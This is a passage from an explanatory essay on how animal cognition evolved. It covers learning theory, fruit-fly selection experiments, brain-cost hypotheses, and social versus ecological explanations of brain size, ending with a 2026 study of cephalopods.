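Macphail wanted to discount differences in bodies and senses when comparing intelligence. Barton and Barrett think this is impossible. They argue that primate brains have no clear boundary between the parts used for seeing and the parts used for thinking, because regions that process vision also contribute to attention, working memory and judgements of number.

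Barton and Barrett also cite a test in which an experimenter repeatedly hides an object in one location and then, in full view, hides it in another. Young infants often keep searching the first location, and psychologists have taken this to mean that they lack a stable idea of the object. But infants who fail can pass if they are standing rather than sitting, or if the experimenter puts weights on their arms at the right moment, and these changes should not matter if passing depended only on a mental concept.

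On this view, asking whether octopuses have human-like memory or planning means looking for human categories in an animal that works differently. An octopus's severed arm, for example, can go on exploring, unlike a human limb. Barton and Barrett say that psychologists ask whether crows are "feathered apes" but never whether apes are wingless crows. They accept that behaviour has converged, and that vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods (the group that includes insects) separately evolved complex brains along with complex movement, but they deny that similar behaviour is evidence of similar thinking.

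The infant results show that a test score never measures thought alone, but different bodies may still support similar ways of solving problems. The kea's judgements about proportions are hard to trace to anything peculiar to a parrot's body. If Barton and Barrett are right, we can count how many times flexible behaviour evolved, but not how many times general cognition did.

In *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017) are more willing to infer thinking from behaviour. They call behaviour flexible if experience can change the rules behind it throughout an animal's life. Psychologists often reject a complex explanation of such behaviour if a simpler one is possible. Mikhalevich and colleagues object that someone can almost always invent a simpler explanation, and that evolution does not reliably favour simple mechanisms.

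They propose looking at habitat and anatomy as well. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs, an extinct group of marine reptiles, separately evolved back fins and tail fins, so a biologist who found a tail fin on a new marine vertebrate could expect a back fin too. In the same way, if flexible behaviour, a varied habitat and large brain regions for combining information regularly occur together, each is evidence of complex cognition. Octopuses and cuttlefish, for example, hunt moving prey and have a brain lobe for learning and memory. Their relative the nautilus scavenges, lacks the lobe and has poor long-term memory.

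Distant lineages are especially informative because a pattern that recurs in molluscs and vertebrates is unlikely to be a quirk of either. But the evidence for the pattern comes from different abilities in different groups: navigation in fish, memory for nests in cowbirds, and opening a puzzle box in hyenas. It is better evidence for various kinds of complex cognition than for a single general ability.

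### Tuned learning

In *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, Lotem and Halpern (2025) propose that the same basic learning process can produce either narrow or flexible behaviour. They model an animal's knowledge as a network of things it has noticed and the links between them. Each encounter strengthens a memory, which then fades unless it becomes strong enough to last. In their example, an encounter adds 1 unit of strength, the memory loses 0.1 units a minute, and it becomes permanent at 4 units. The memory of something the animal sees every five minutes becomes permanent within 30 to 40 minutes, but the memory of something it sees once an hour never does. Natural selection can adjust these rates and what the animal pays attention to.

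The rates matter most for chunking, or treating a combination as a unit with its own meaning. Twenty elements can form more than a million combinations, so an animal has to forget nearly all of them. Cleaner fish, which eat parasites off other fish, have to learn which combinations to keep. A visiting fish leaves if it has to wait, while a resident stays, so a cleaner that serves the visitor first usually gets two meals. To learn this, it has to remember "visitor, then resident" as a unit. But if it forms chunks too quickly, it also learns from the rare occasions when it served the resident first and still got two meals because another visitor arrived. Adult cleaner fish have beaten chimpanzees and orangutans at a version of this task, which suggests that well-tuned learning can matter more than a large brain.

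Tuning also affects flexibility. An animal that stores the parts of a route separately can recombine them to find a new route to food, which it cannot do if it stores the whole route as one chunk. Lotem and Halpern suggest that different tuning explains why people quickly learn to tell the sequence AB from BA, while other animals need hundreds of trials. But Ghirlanda and colleagues, who documented that gap, think humans have a different mechanism.

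Bastos and Taylor doubt that association explains everything birds do. New Caledonian crows have planned three steps ahead, fetching one tool to get another and then food, when they could not see all the parts of the problem at once. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a network that an animal can search for new routes does much more than link a cue to a reward. The tuning account has worked in simulations, but its elements do not correspond to particular neurons, and Lotem and Halpern expect to have to revise it.

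If this account is broadly right, distant lineages adjusted a kind of learning that is widespread among animals, without each having to invent general cognition. How flexible that learning became depended on how regular their surroundings were and which regularities were worth remembering. We could then learn a good deal from the animal record about which habitats make simple learning flexible, but little about how hard it is to evolve learning from nothing.

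## When does natural selection favour learning and a costly brain?

Most animals can learn something, but learning has drawbacks. A young bird that must learn which berries are safe loses time and may poison itself, while a bird born with the right preferences avoids both. Natural selection should favour better learning only where the benefits outweigh such drawbacks.

### When a learner beats an inherited habit

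According to *On the Evolution of Learning*, the biologist David Stephens argued in 1991 that learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one. If nothing changes between generations, an inherited habit works just as well and uses fewer resources. If events are completely unpredictable, there is nothing to learn from past experience.

A simple example shows how these conditions interact. Suppose an animal repeatedly chooses between two foods, earning 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. An animal with an inherited habit chooses correctly with probability p, which is high if the same food has been best for many generations. A learner makes L choices in its life. It guesses for the first k of them and gets half of these right. After that it is right with probability r, which is high if experience is a reliable guide. Learning also costs c per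 choice, for instance in energy for the brain. The learner's average payoff is

[0.5k + r(L − k)]/L − c

The table compares the two animals when k is 10 and c is 0.1.

| Situation | p | r | L | Payoff of habit | Payoff of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short life | 0.6 | 0.85 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.575 |
| Long life | 0.6 | 0.85 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.715 |
| Little change between generations | 0.8 | 0.85 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.715 |
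| Unreliable experience | 0.6 | 0.65 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.535 |

In the short life, the learner spends half its choices guessing and never makes up the loss. With the same p and r, it overtakes the habit if it makes at least 24 choices. In the last two rows, no lifespan is long enough, because even a learner that lived forever would earn only r − c per choice, which is less than p. Faster learning can make up for a short life. A learner that needed 5 guesses instead of 10 would earn 0.66 over 20 choices, more than the habit.

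The example makes learning look worse than it often is, because a real learner need not start by guessing. If it follows the inherited habit for its first 10 choices and then relies on experience, it earns 0.625 over 20 choices, more than either strategy earns alone. On the other hand, all mistakes in the example are equally harmless, whereas some real mistakes are fatal or give no feedback. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) describes how fruit flies with no relevant experience prefer to lay eggs on fruit containing limonene, a citrus substance that helps protect their young from parasitic wasps. A fly that chose badly would be unlikely to find out, because it does not stay to look after its offspring.

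### Evolving better learners in the laboratory

Fruit flies produce a new generation about every two weeks, so biologists can keep them in designed environments and watch what evolves. This lets them control how predictable the environment is, which they cannot measure for extinct animals. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) varied both kinds of change in Stephens's theory this way, change between generations and change within a lifetime.

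In a later experiment, Dunlap and Stephens varied how reliably colours and odours signalled which place to avoid. After 40 generations, some populations learned about odours better than colours and others learned about colours better than odours, as their model had predicted. Dunlap, quoted by her university, called statistical reliability the key variable (UMSL, 2014). The result may explain why rats easily learn to connect a taste with sickness, or a light with an electric shock, but have trouble connecting a taste with a shock or a light with sickness. Rats whose ancestors often fell ill from food would have gained little from associating sickness with light.

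In *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery (2003) tried to breed flies that learned better. Every generation, flies from eight populations could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the jellies contained quinine, which tastes bitter to flies. Mery then offered fresh jellies without quinine for two more three-hour periods, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last period on the fruit that had not been bitter. The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so an inherited preference for either fruit was useless in the long run. Within each generation, however, the fruit that was bitter in the first period was always the wrong one to lay eggs on in the last. The experiment therefore combined the two conditions that Stephens thought would favour learning. Eight control populations never encountered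 quinine.

From about generation 15, the selected flies clearly avoided the fruit that had been bitter. Mery estimated that by generation 23, better learning gave them a 15% advantage over the controls in reproductive success under these rules. The selected flies changed their preference after 45 minutes of exposure to the bitter fruit, while the controls needed two to four hours. The selected flies also remembered for at least three hours, while the controls had forgotten after two. With enough exposure, the controls responded just as strongly, so selection had made the flies learn faster and remember longer without raising the best performance they could reach.

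The selected flies' improvement extended beyond oranges and pineapples to apple and tomato jelly. In *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, a review of this work, Mery's supervisor Kawecki reports that they were also better at avoiding an odour that had come before a violent shaking, a task that involves no egg-laying or bitter taste. He concludes that evolution had acted on a quite general ability to learn what to avoid. That seems right for the tasks tested, but they all involved smell or taste. The flies may have become better at learning about odours, like some of Dunlap and Stephens's populations, and no better at learning about colours or places.

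These experiments also suggest why wild flies learn slowly. Learning faster would probably do them more harm than good. A lack of useful genetic variation is unlikely to be the main reason, because Mery started with wild flies from Basel, and within a year their descendants were learning much faster. Selection does not always succeed, though. Kawecki mentions one failed attempt to breed flies that were better at the shaking task.

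This applies to small improvements in an ability that flies already had. Fifty generations of selection did not produce a new kind of cognition, so the experiment is not evidence that planning or reasoning would evolve as easily.

### Learning where nothing changes

Stephens's theory implies that learning should not evolve where the same choice is always best. Mery and Kawecki (2004) tested this in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila* by making the same fruit the right choice in every generation, and found that learning could still evolve. A possible reason, suggested by the example above, is that a population's inherited habits may be poor when it first enters a constant habitat, so p is low and selection favours learning until those habits improve.

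Learning can also change how fast inborn preferences evolve. Kawecki describes two pairs of fly populations in this experiment. Selection favoured a preference for orange in one pair and for pineapple in the other, and in each pair only one population could learn from quinine which fruit to avoid. The chance to learn slowed the evolution of an inborn preference for orange but sped up the evolution of one for pineapple.

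Kawecki suggests that the difference arose because the flies already slightly preferred orange. Where orange was right, learning helped nearly all of them choose it, which hid their inherited differences. Where pineapple was right, flies with a strong bias towards orange rarely tried pineapple and learned little. Those with a weaker bias learned more, which widened their lead. Kawecki treats this explanation as a hypothesis, but the finding that learning sped up evolution was the first direct evidence for the Baldwin effect, an idea from the 1890s that learning can guide the evolution of instinct.

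### What better learning costs

The flies Mery selected for better learning were worse at competing for scarce food. He put ten of their eggs in a vial with ten eggs from a white-eyed strain and very little yeast, and did the same with eggs from control populations. The red-eyed flies made up about 55% of the survivors when they came from the selected populations and about 80% when they came from the controls. When food was plentiful, there was no difference. To check whether inbreeding had weakened the selected populations, Mery crossed them with one another, but their offspring competed just as poorly.

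During selection, the larvae had enough food, so this disadvantage hardly affected the better learners. In nature, fly larvae often crowd together on small patches of rotting fruit. The same genes might not have spread there, even if learning had been just as useful to the adults.

Kawecki also reports that selected females lived 15% shorter lives than the controls, and selected males 10% shorter, though wild flies rarely live long enough for this to matter. Mery reports that having to learn every day reduced the number of eggs laid by selected females but not by controls. Conversely, when Kawecki's group bred flies to survive on very poor food, the flies became worse at learning, and flies from populations that had evolved to age slowly also learned poorly. But resistance to parasitic wasps did not decline as learning improved.

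If learning is costly, it should decline when it stops being useful. Male flies normally compete for females and choose among them. Zimmer (2014), in the New York Times, describes an experiment in which Brian Hollis and Kawecki forced male flies into monogamy. After a few dozen generations, the flies had become worse at learning.

In 2013, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, the two groups' brain sizes differed by about 9%. Large-brained females did better on a test of learning about numbers, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced about 19% fewer offspring. The experiment supports the view that brains compete with other organs for energy, although a single learning test is weak evidence of how general the benefit was.

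### Feeding a large brain

The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and up to half in infants. In *The brain's bootstrapping problem and its consequences*, van Schaik, Song and colleagues defend the expensive brain hypothesis, which holds that the size of a species' brain depends largely on how much energy the animal can supply without interruption. A starving animal can let its fat and muscle shrink, but a cut in the brain's energy supply generally does lasting harm. The worst season may therefore limit brain size more than the average one. Large brains could fail to evolve even in a habitat full of problems worth solving if food there regularly runs out.

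Young animals face an additional difficulty because they have to build a brain before they have the skills it will eventually give them. A young mammal's brain is larger relative to its body than an adult's, and it uses more energy per gram while its connections are forming. The young animal is also worse at finding food and often has to give way to adults. A larger brain makes this problem worse.

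Van Schaik and colleagues propose that parents solve this problem by providing food and warmth. Birds that hatch helpless and rely on their parents for food grow larger brains, for their size, than birds that feed themselves soon after hatching. Across 1,176 bird species, the duration of parental feeding strongly predicted adult brain size. Once the analysis included this duration, the usual measures of social and ecological challenge explained little. Among mammals, species in which fathers or other helpers feed or carry the young also tend to have larger brains.

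These comparisons do not settle whether parental care or large brains came first. Parents with large brains may be better at finding extra food for their young, so parental care could be partly a result of intelligence. Parental feeding also cannot be the only way to support a large brain. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) points out that many octopuses and squid have some of the largest brains among invertebrates, even though they die after breeding once and so have little opportunity for extended care of their young.

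The cognitive buffer hypothesis holds that a large brain allows flexible behaviour that protects an animal from hardship, so it lives longer and has more time to breed. This would compensate for the extra time it needs to grow up. In the worked example, the hypothesis suggests that learning can increase L, the number of choices in a lifetime, whereas the expensive brain hypothesis is about c, the cost of learning.

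Some evidence supports the idea of a buffer. Van Schaik and colleagues report that larger-brained species avoid predators better and are more likely to survive when people introduce them to new areas. Larger brains go with longer lives in mammals, birds and frogs. But reptiles show no such link, and Basava and colleagues cite a study of whales and dolphins in which species with larger brains had shorter lives. Cephalopods also combine large brains with short lives. Even where the link exists, long life could have favoured larger brains rather than the reverse, because an animal that already lives long for some other reason has more time to profit from what it learns. Survival in new areas is better evidence for a buffer, because those animals faced difficulties their instincts had not prepared them for.

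### A model of brains and knowledge

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues combined these costs and benefits in a mathematical model, which Basava and colleagues summarise. It makes three assumptions:

- A larger brain is costly, because it needs more calories and takes longer to develop.
- A larger brain can store and manage more adaptive knowledge, which means anything that helps an animal find food, avoid predators or get mates.
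- More adaptive knowledge helps an animal survive or have more offspring.

Each simulated animal has a brain size, a stock of knowledge, and a tendency to learn either by itself or from others. Muthukrishna and colleagues varied conditions including how well animals can discover things alone, how accurately they can copy, and how much knowledge improves survival. How much knowledge improves survival depends on how many calories the habitat offers. An octopus that works out how to open a clam gets a meal that helps to feed its brain, but where prey is scarce, the same ability would bring in too few calories to support the brain it requires.

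Under most conditions, the simulated animals came to rely mainly on what they learned on their own. They could still evolve large brains if knowledge brought enough benefit in their habitat. Muthukrishna and colleagues had been trying to explain primates and did not expect this outcome. Basava and colleagues named it the asocial brain hypothesis and tested it on cephalopods, and their results bear on the debate over ecological and social pressures.

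A smaller range of conditions led to animals that learned mainly from others. Copying had to be accurate enough to teach an animal more than it could discover alone. Suppose an animal can discover five useful tricks by itself, and its mother knows eight. If it can copy only half of hers, it gets four and would do better alone. If it can copy three quarters, it gets six and does better by copying.

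In a narrow part of that range, the animals came to depend almost entirely on learning from others, and knowledge and brain size drove each other upwards. This is the model's version of cumulative culture, in which knowledge builds up over generations beyond what one individual could discover. Its authors think it describes the human path. This outcome required accurate copying and access to many individuals who differed in how much they knew, so that learners could find someone worth copying.

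"Most conditions" here means most of the settings that the modellers tried. Nobody knows how often real habitats match each of them, so this doesn't show that solitary cleverness is common in nature or that cumulative culture is rare. The useful result is the order of difficulty, since cumulative culture requires everything that ordinary social learning requires and more.

The model also reveals little about how general an animal's cognition is. It treats all knowledge as interchangeable, so a nutcracker's memory for thousands of seed caches counts the same as an ability to solve new problems. It combines brain size, complexity and neuron density into one number. It can therefore suggest where large stores of knowledge should evolve, but the animals that evolve them might be specialists.

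### Does better cognition pay in the wild?

Laboratory studies of flies support the assumption that knowledge helps animals survive and breed, but wild animals are harder to study. Zrelec, Zini and colleagues (2013), in *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, released flies into large greenhouses full of plants. Flies that had tasted good apple and bitter orange were more likely to enter apple-scented traps than flies with the opposite experience, even after a night without either smell. Flies therefore use what they learn when they have room to roam, and Zrelec and colleagues take this as support for the view that even small, short-lived insects use learned cues in nature. Laboratory tests in cramped containers had left that open, because some ability to learn might persist merely as a by-product of the adaptability that a developing nervous system needs.

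A more direct approach is to test the cognition of individual animals and record how well they survive and breed. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 such studies on 26 species, most of them birds. Fitness is an animal's success in passing on its genes, but most of the studies used a substitute, such as survival to the next year or the number of chicks raised in one season. Of the 211 relationships reported between cognition and fitness, 149 (71%) were not statistically significant. Animals that did better on the tests had higher fitness in 48 cases and lower fitness in 14.

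Madden and colleagues counted results instead of pooling effect sizes because they doubted that a formal meta-analysis would be robust. Such a count can mislead, since a study too small to detect an effect counts the same as a large study that finds none. But the results don't look like pure chance. If cognition made no difference and researchers reported every test, about 11 of the 211 relationships should be significant at the usual 5% threshold, and half of those should be negative. In fact, 62 were significant, and more than three quarters of those were positive.

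Selective reporting could account for some of the surplus. None of the researchers had pre-registered their study by publicly committing to an analysis before collecting data. More than two thirds of the significant relationships were restricted, for example to one sex or age group, and a researcher who tests enough subgroups will eventually find a significant result by chance. However, restrictions were nearly as common among the other results, and some researchers may have had good reasons to expect an effect in only one group.

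Poor measurement could have the opposite effect and hide real benefits. Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues (2025), in *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, point out that most studies last only two or three years and test few animals. A bird may fail a test because it is frightened or not hungry, and its breeding success in one year may be a poor guide to its lifetime success. If clever animals benefit mainly during rare disasters, a short study will usually miss that benefit.

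Measurement error can greatly weaken the observed correlation between learning ability and fitness. Suppose the true correlation between learning ability and lifetime fitness is 0.3, and that the learning test and the fitness measure each have a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of the variation in scores reflects real differences. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.3 × √(0.4 × 0.4), or 0.12. A researcher needs about 85 animals for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, but about 540 for a correlation of 0.12.

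Noise cannot be the whole explanation, though. If real benefits were just hard to detect, larger studies should find them more often. Madden and colleagues found that significant results became rarer as samples grew, as we would expect if many of the positive results from small studies were flukes. The larger studies may also have used cruder tests, but the pattern makes it unlikely that small samples have hidden a strong, general advantage.

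Two other patterns in the review are more favourable to general cognition. Significant results were more common for broad abilities, such as problem-solving, than for specific ones, such as remembering a location, and more common for survival than for reproduction. Madden and colleagues had expected more significant results for specific abilities, because researchers can choose ones with an obvious use. Selection may act on broad abilities as a whole, but the result could also arise without a general ability, because a problem-solving test draws on many separate skills, any one of which might help an animal survive.

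One of the most convincing individual cases involves a specific ability, spatial memory. Mountain chickadees hide food and depend on it during harsh winters, and Sol and colleagues report that birds with better spatial memory are more likely to survive until spring. Differences in this memory are strongly heritable, so selection can act on them. Studies of learning in wild Australian magpies and New Zealand robins, however, found no significant heritable variation, so even a real advantage for fast learners in those populations might change little in the next generation.

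A weak relationship today is also compatible with strong selection in the past. Once better learning would do a population as much harm as good, animals slightly better or worse than average at learning will leave about the same number of offspring. Mery's flies had presumably reached such a balance in the wild, and selection became strong only when he changed their conditions. Studying living animals in familiar habitats may therefore reveal little about the pressures that first made their ancestors clever. The review is still evidence against the idea that being cleverer is nearly always an advantage, and so against expecting intelligence to keep increasing wherever animals can learn.

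## Were the pressures mainly ecological or social?

If better cognition is an advantage only under some conditions, the clever lineages may have shared unusual conditions. Biologists have looked for those conditions mainly in how animals live together and in how they find food and avoid predators.

The social brain hypothesis holds that large brains evolved mainly to handle the demands of group life. According to Ashton, Thornton and Ridley's *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (2018), an animal in a group has to keep up several relationships, monitor other members and recognise good partners for cooperation, and it may also have to outwit rivals. If the animals that do this best leave the most offspring, the next generation faces cleverer rivals, and the demands rise again. Most ecological problems lack this feedback. Fruit trees, for example, do not become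 harder to find because monkeys get cleverer. Contests between predators and prey, however, have something like it.

Ecological alternatives to the social hypothesis involve several kinds of problem. One is extractive foraging, or getting food out of shells, skins or crevices. Another is finding food that is scattered or seasonal. Spider monkeys, which eat unpredictable fruit, have larger brains for their size than howler monkeys, which eat widely available leaves. Grey-cheeked mangabeys seem to decide whether to return to a tree by remembering how ripe its fruit was and what the weather has been since. Habitats that change between seasons or years could favour flexible behaviour more generally. Predation is another candidate, especially for octopuses and squid, whose soft bodies make them vulnerable.

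These hypotheses make different predictions about species that are alike in one respect and differ in the other. Among species with similar food and habitats, the social brain hypothesis predicts larger brains in those with larger or more complicated groups. Among species with similar social lives, the ecological hypotheses predict larger brains in those with harder food or more variable habitats. Researchers usually test both at once with an equation such as

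log(brain size) = a + b × log(body size) + c × (ecological demand) + d × (social demand)

The model includes body size because larger animals have larger brains, so c and d describe differences in relative brain size. Most recent studies also adjust for ancestry, because closely related species resemble one another even when their habits differ. A clearly positive c with d near zero favours the ecological explanation, and the reverse favours the social one.

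### Evidence for social pressures

*Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest support for the social brain hypothesis, pooling 584 effect sizes from 103 studies across 17 orders of animals. Animals that were more social tended to have better cognition, whether the studies compared species, individuals of one species, or animals that had grown up in different social conditions. The strength of the effect did not differ significantly between brain anatomy and test scores, or between captive and wild animals.

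Basava and colleagues note that nearly all of these studies were on primates, other mammals and birds, and that insects were the only invertebrates. A positive average effect also does not show that group life matters more than food, since both could favour larger brains. Some of the experiments on development used rats raised in isolation. Ashton and colleagues warn that isolation is probably very stressful for a social animal, so a poor score may reflect damage rather than a lack of social problems to learn from.

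Studies of wild animals avoid that difficulty. Ashton and colleagues gave four tests to wild Australian magpies living near Perth in 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds. The tests measured self-restraint, learning which cue marked food, relearning when the cue changed, and memory for places. Birds that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and birds from larger groups did better overall. Differences in food intake, body size, fear of new objects and time spent on the task did not explain the link with group size.

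Ashton and colleagues also tested young magpies 100, 200 and 300 days after they left the nest, and the link between group size and test scores emerged only as the birds got older. This suggests that growing up in a large group improves a magpie's cognition. It is weaker evidence that group life selected for better cognition over generations, particularly because other work on these magpies has found no significant heritable variation in learning. Females with higher scores did breed more successfully, so selection could favour better cognition if some of the differences turned out to be genetic.

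Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, compared two populations of a small cichlid fish that shelters in empty shells on the bed of Lake Tanganyika. At one site, shells cover the lake bed and a fish has about six neighbours within half a metre. At the other, 14 kilometres away, shells lie more than ten metres apart and a fish usually has only its mate nearby. Underwater cameras recorded 0.83 social acts a minute at the crowded site and 0.12 at the sparse one. Feeding rates were almost the same at both sites, so extra food is unlikely to account for a difference in brains.

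At average body weight, fish from the crowded site had brains about 17% larger than those from the other site. Their telencephalon, a forebrain region that helps fish make social decisions, was also larger relative to the rest of the brain. These differences are large for members of one species with similar diets and predators, but the brain data came from only 43 fish and the behaviour data from 17 others. The main problem is that the study compares only two sites. Anything else that differs between them could have caused the difference in brains, including the shells themselves, since a dense shell bed is a more complicated place to live than open sand. The study also does not show whether the difference is genetic or develops as the fish grow up, and the researchers did not test what the larger brains could do.

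### Evidence for ecological pressures

The social brain hypothesis began with primates, so evidence against it in primates would matter most. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) compared more than 140 species, a much larger sample than in earlier studies. After they controlled for body size and ancestry, fruit-eating primates had larger brains than leaf-eating ones, but several measures of social life, including group size, did not predict brain size.

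In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien explains that the project began with two contradictory findings. One earlier study found the largest relative brain sizes in monogamous primates, while another found them in species where several males and several females live and mate together. Both teams said their results supported the social brain hypothesis, because each considered its largest-brained group to have the most complex social life. Since both results can be counted as support, the hypothesis needs a stricter definition of social complexity before anyone can test it.

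The link with fruit has two possible explanations. Fruit grows in scattered patches, ripens at different times and often has to be peeled or opened, so finding and eating it may require more intelligence. It is also richer in energy than leaves, so it may simply supply the energy a large brain needs. Diet is a selection pressure for cognition only under the first explanation.

Studies that test animals directly do not have to rely on brain size alone. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes a 2014 study by Evan MacLean and colleagues of 567 animals from 36 species, using two tests of self-control. One was the hiding test that young infants often fail, in which an object moves from its usual place to a new one in full view. In the other, an animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent one, and the animal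 failed if it reached straight for the visible food and bumped into the wall. Species with larger brains in absolute terms did better. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but species that lived in larger groups did not.

This is some of the best evidence against the social brain hypothesis, since the same researchers found a role for diet but none for group size. Later work complicates this result. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds match apes despite their far smaller brains, and *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* found that even great tits do well on the cylinder test. According to *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, the link with diet can reverse within a species, as common pheasants that did badly on such tests ate a wider range of foods.

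Both tests measure whether an animal can stop itself from making a movement. Turning down a small reward now for a larger one later takes a harder kind of self-control, because the animal has to compare something it can see with something it cannot. In *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, Dunbar and Shultz (2025) argue that self-control helps primates stay with their group, and that researchers have looked for its benefits in the wrong place. A monkey that wants to keep eating when its group moves on has to stop or be left behind. In baboons, the risk that a group will split up rises with its size and the distance it travels each day.

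Dunbar and Shultz reanalysed MacLean's results and several other primate data sets, and concluded that self-control helps primates keep their groups together. They counted group size and daily travel as social measures, and home range and the share of fruit in the diet as foraging measures. Many biologists would count daily travel as foraging too, because primates travel to reach food. Dunbar and Shultz reply that home range determines which food patches a group can choose between, whereas daily travel determines only how many it visits, and that larger groups must visit more. Their reasoning is coherent, but the result depends partly on how they sorted the variables. The main primate data sets also cover only 7 to 18 species each.

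Birds provide much larger samples. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, estimated brain size in 4,744 museum specimens from 1,217 species by filling the skulls with lead shot. They used 15 years of satellite images to estimate how much plant growth varied across each species' range. Among birds that stay in one region all year, those in places with more variation between seasons or between years had larger brains for their body size. Three measures of social life (mating system, breeding in colonies and foraging in groups) had no link with brain size.

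Environmental variation accounted for only 4% of the variation in brain size across all these birds, though it accounted for 44% among owls. Sayol and colleagues also could not rule out that large-brained species were simply the ones able to settle in seasonal regions. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* later pointed out that some year-round residents of these regions, such as grouse, do not have large brains. Sayol and colleagues suggest that such birds get through the winter on poor food that is always available, such as conifer needles, and so have little need to explore or learn. Harsh habitats can evidently favour a gut that can handle poor food instead of a large brain.

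*Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) extended the comparison to 1,886 species. Brain size depended strongly on how birds forage and on how developed their chicks are at hatching. Social bonds and territorial behaviour also had effects, but these were the opposite of what the social brain hypothesis predicts.

Results from other animals are mixed. An early analysis found that social carnivores had larger brains than solitary ones, but according to *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans*, the pattern disappeared when researchers left out the dog family. Bears mostly live alone and have large brains for their size. Basava and colleagues describe a study in which solitary African mole-rats had larger brains, with more neurons, than social ones. Among whales and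 dolphins, species that live in medium-sized groups have the largest brains. Solitary reptiles have larger brains for their size than social reptiles, but reptiles in complex habitats do not have larger brains than other reptiles, so neither hypothesis explains reptile brain size well.

### The cephalopod study

Most of these animals are vertebrates, and many live in groups. Cephalopods are a better test of whether large brains can evolve without group life, because many live alone and hardly care for their young, and some eat each other. In July 2026, Basava and colleagues published their test of the asocial brain hypothesis, which holds that solitary learners can evolve large brains in rich habitats. For cephalopods, the hypothesis predicts that brain size increases with habitat richness and that its link with sociality is weak, absent or negative. The researchers had publicly registered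 these predictions in advance.

The researchers read 3,933 papers and collected data on 115 variables for 79 species, about a tenth of all living octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. These were the species with comparable measurements of adult brains. Only habitat, depth and sociality had complete enough data for the main analysis. They measured brain size as the volume of the central nervous system, and body size as the length of the mantle, the muscular sac that holds the organs. Their statistical model accounted for body size, shared ancestry and how much scientists had studied each species.

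The table gives the main estimates in standard deviations of log brain size. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the model.

| Comparison | Estimated effect on brain size | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Living on or near the seafloor instead of in open water | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
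| Greater maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Living in schools instead of alone | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |
| The same, among squid and cuttlefish only | −0.24 | −0.76 to 0.25 |

Species that live near the seafloor or in shallower water tend to have larger brains. The estimate for the seafloor is large, given that an increase of one standard deviation in body length goes with an increase of about 0.75 in brain size. It is also imprecise, with an interval that runs from almost nothing to more than the effect of body length.

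Living in schools is not associated with larger brains. The interval includes zero, so the study does not establish that sociality makes brains smaller, but it makes the clear positive effect predicted by the social brain hypothesis unlikely. The result for squid and cuttlefish alone is important because no octopus in the sample lives in schools, so the overall figure could otherwise reflect a difference between octopuses and the other species. Analysed separately, 11 species that live alone but tolerate neighbours had slightly larger brains (0.37, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.79), but this evidence is tentative because the group is small and varied.

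Defenders of the social brain hypothesis could object that a school of squid is the wrong kind of group to test it. They usually mean groups whose members know one another and form lasting bonds, and few if any cephalopods live like that. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether such bonds would favour larger brains in cephalopods. Solitary octopuses have large brains and flexible behaviour, however, so an animal can evolve both without lasting bonds.

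The measure of ecology is also indirect. Basava and colleagues used seafloor and shallow-water habitats because these generally have more energy and species than the open ocean or the deep sea. They did not measure how many calories each species could obtain or how hard its problems were. As with fruit-eating primates, large brains might reflect difficult problems, a good supply of energy, or both. Predation may matter too, since cephalopods lost their protective outer shells and had to compete with fish. However, data on their predators were too sparse for a reliable test.

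Basava and colleagues warn against reading their results as causal. A complex habitat may select for larger brains, but larger brains may also allow a species to move into a complex habitat. Complex habitats may also be associated with some other trait that evolves together with brain size. The data come from living species at one point in time and fit all three possibilities. Most species are also represented by a single brain, and total volume does not show how the brain is organised.

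Muthukrishna, who led the project, was less guarded when speaking to the public. In the London School of Economics statement *New research finds ecological factors, not social behaviour, explain brain size* (2026), he concluded that "there's more than one path to evolving intelligence." Clever, solitary octopuses support that conclusion even without the regressions. The regressions suggest that large brains in cephalopods are linked more to habitat than to social life.

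### Why the results conflict

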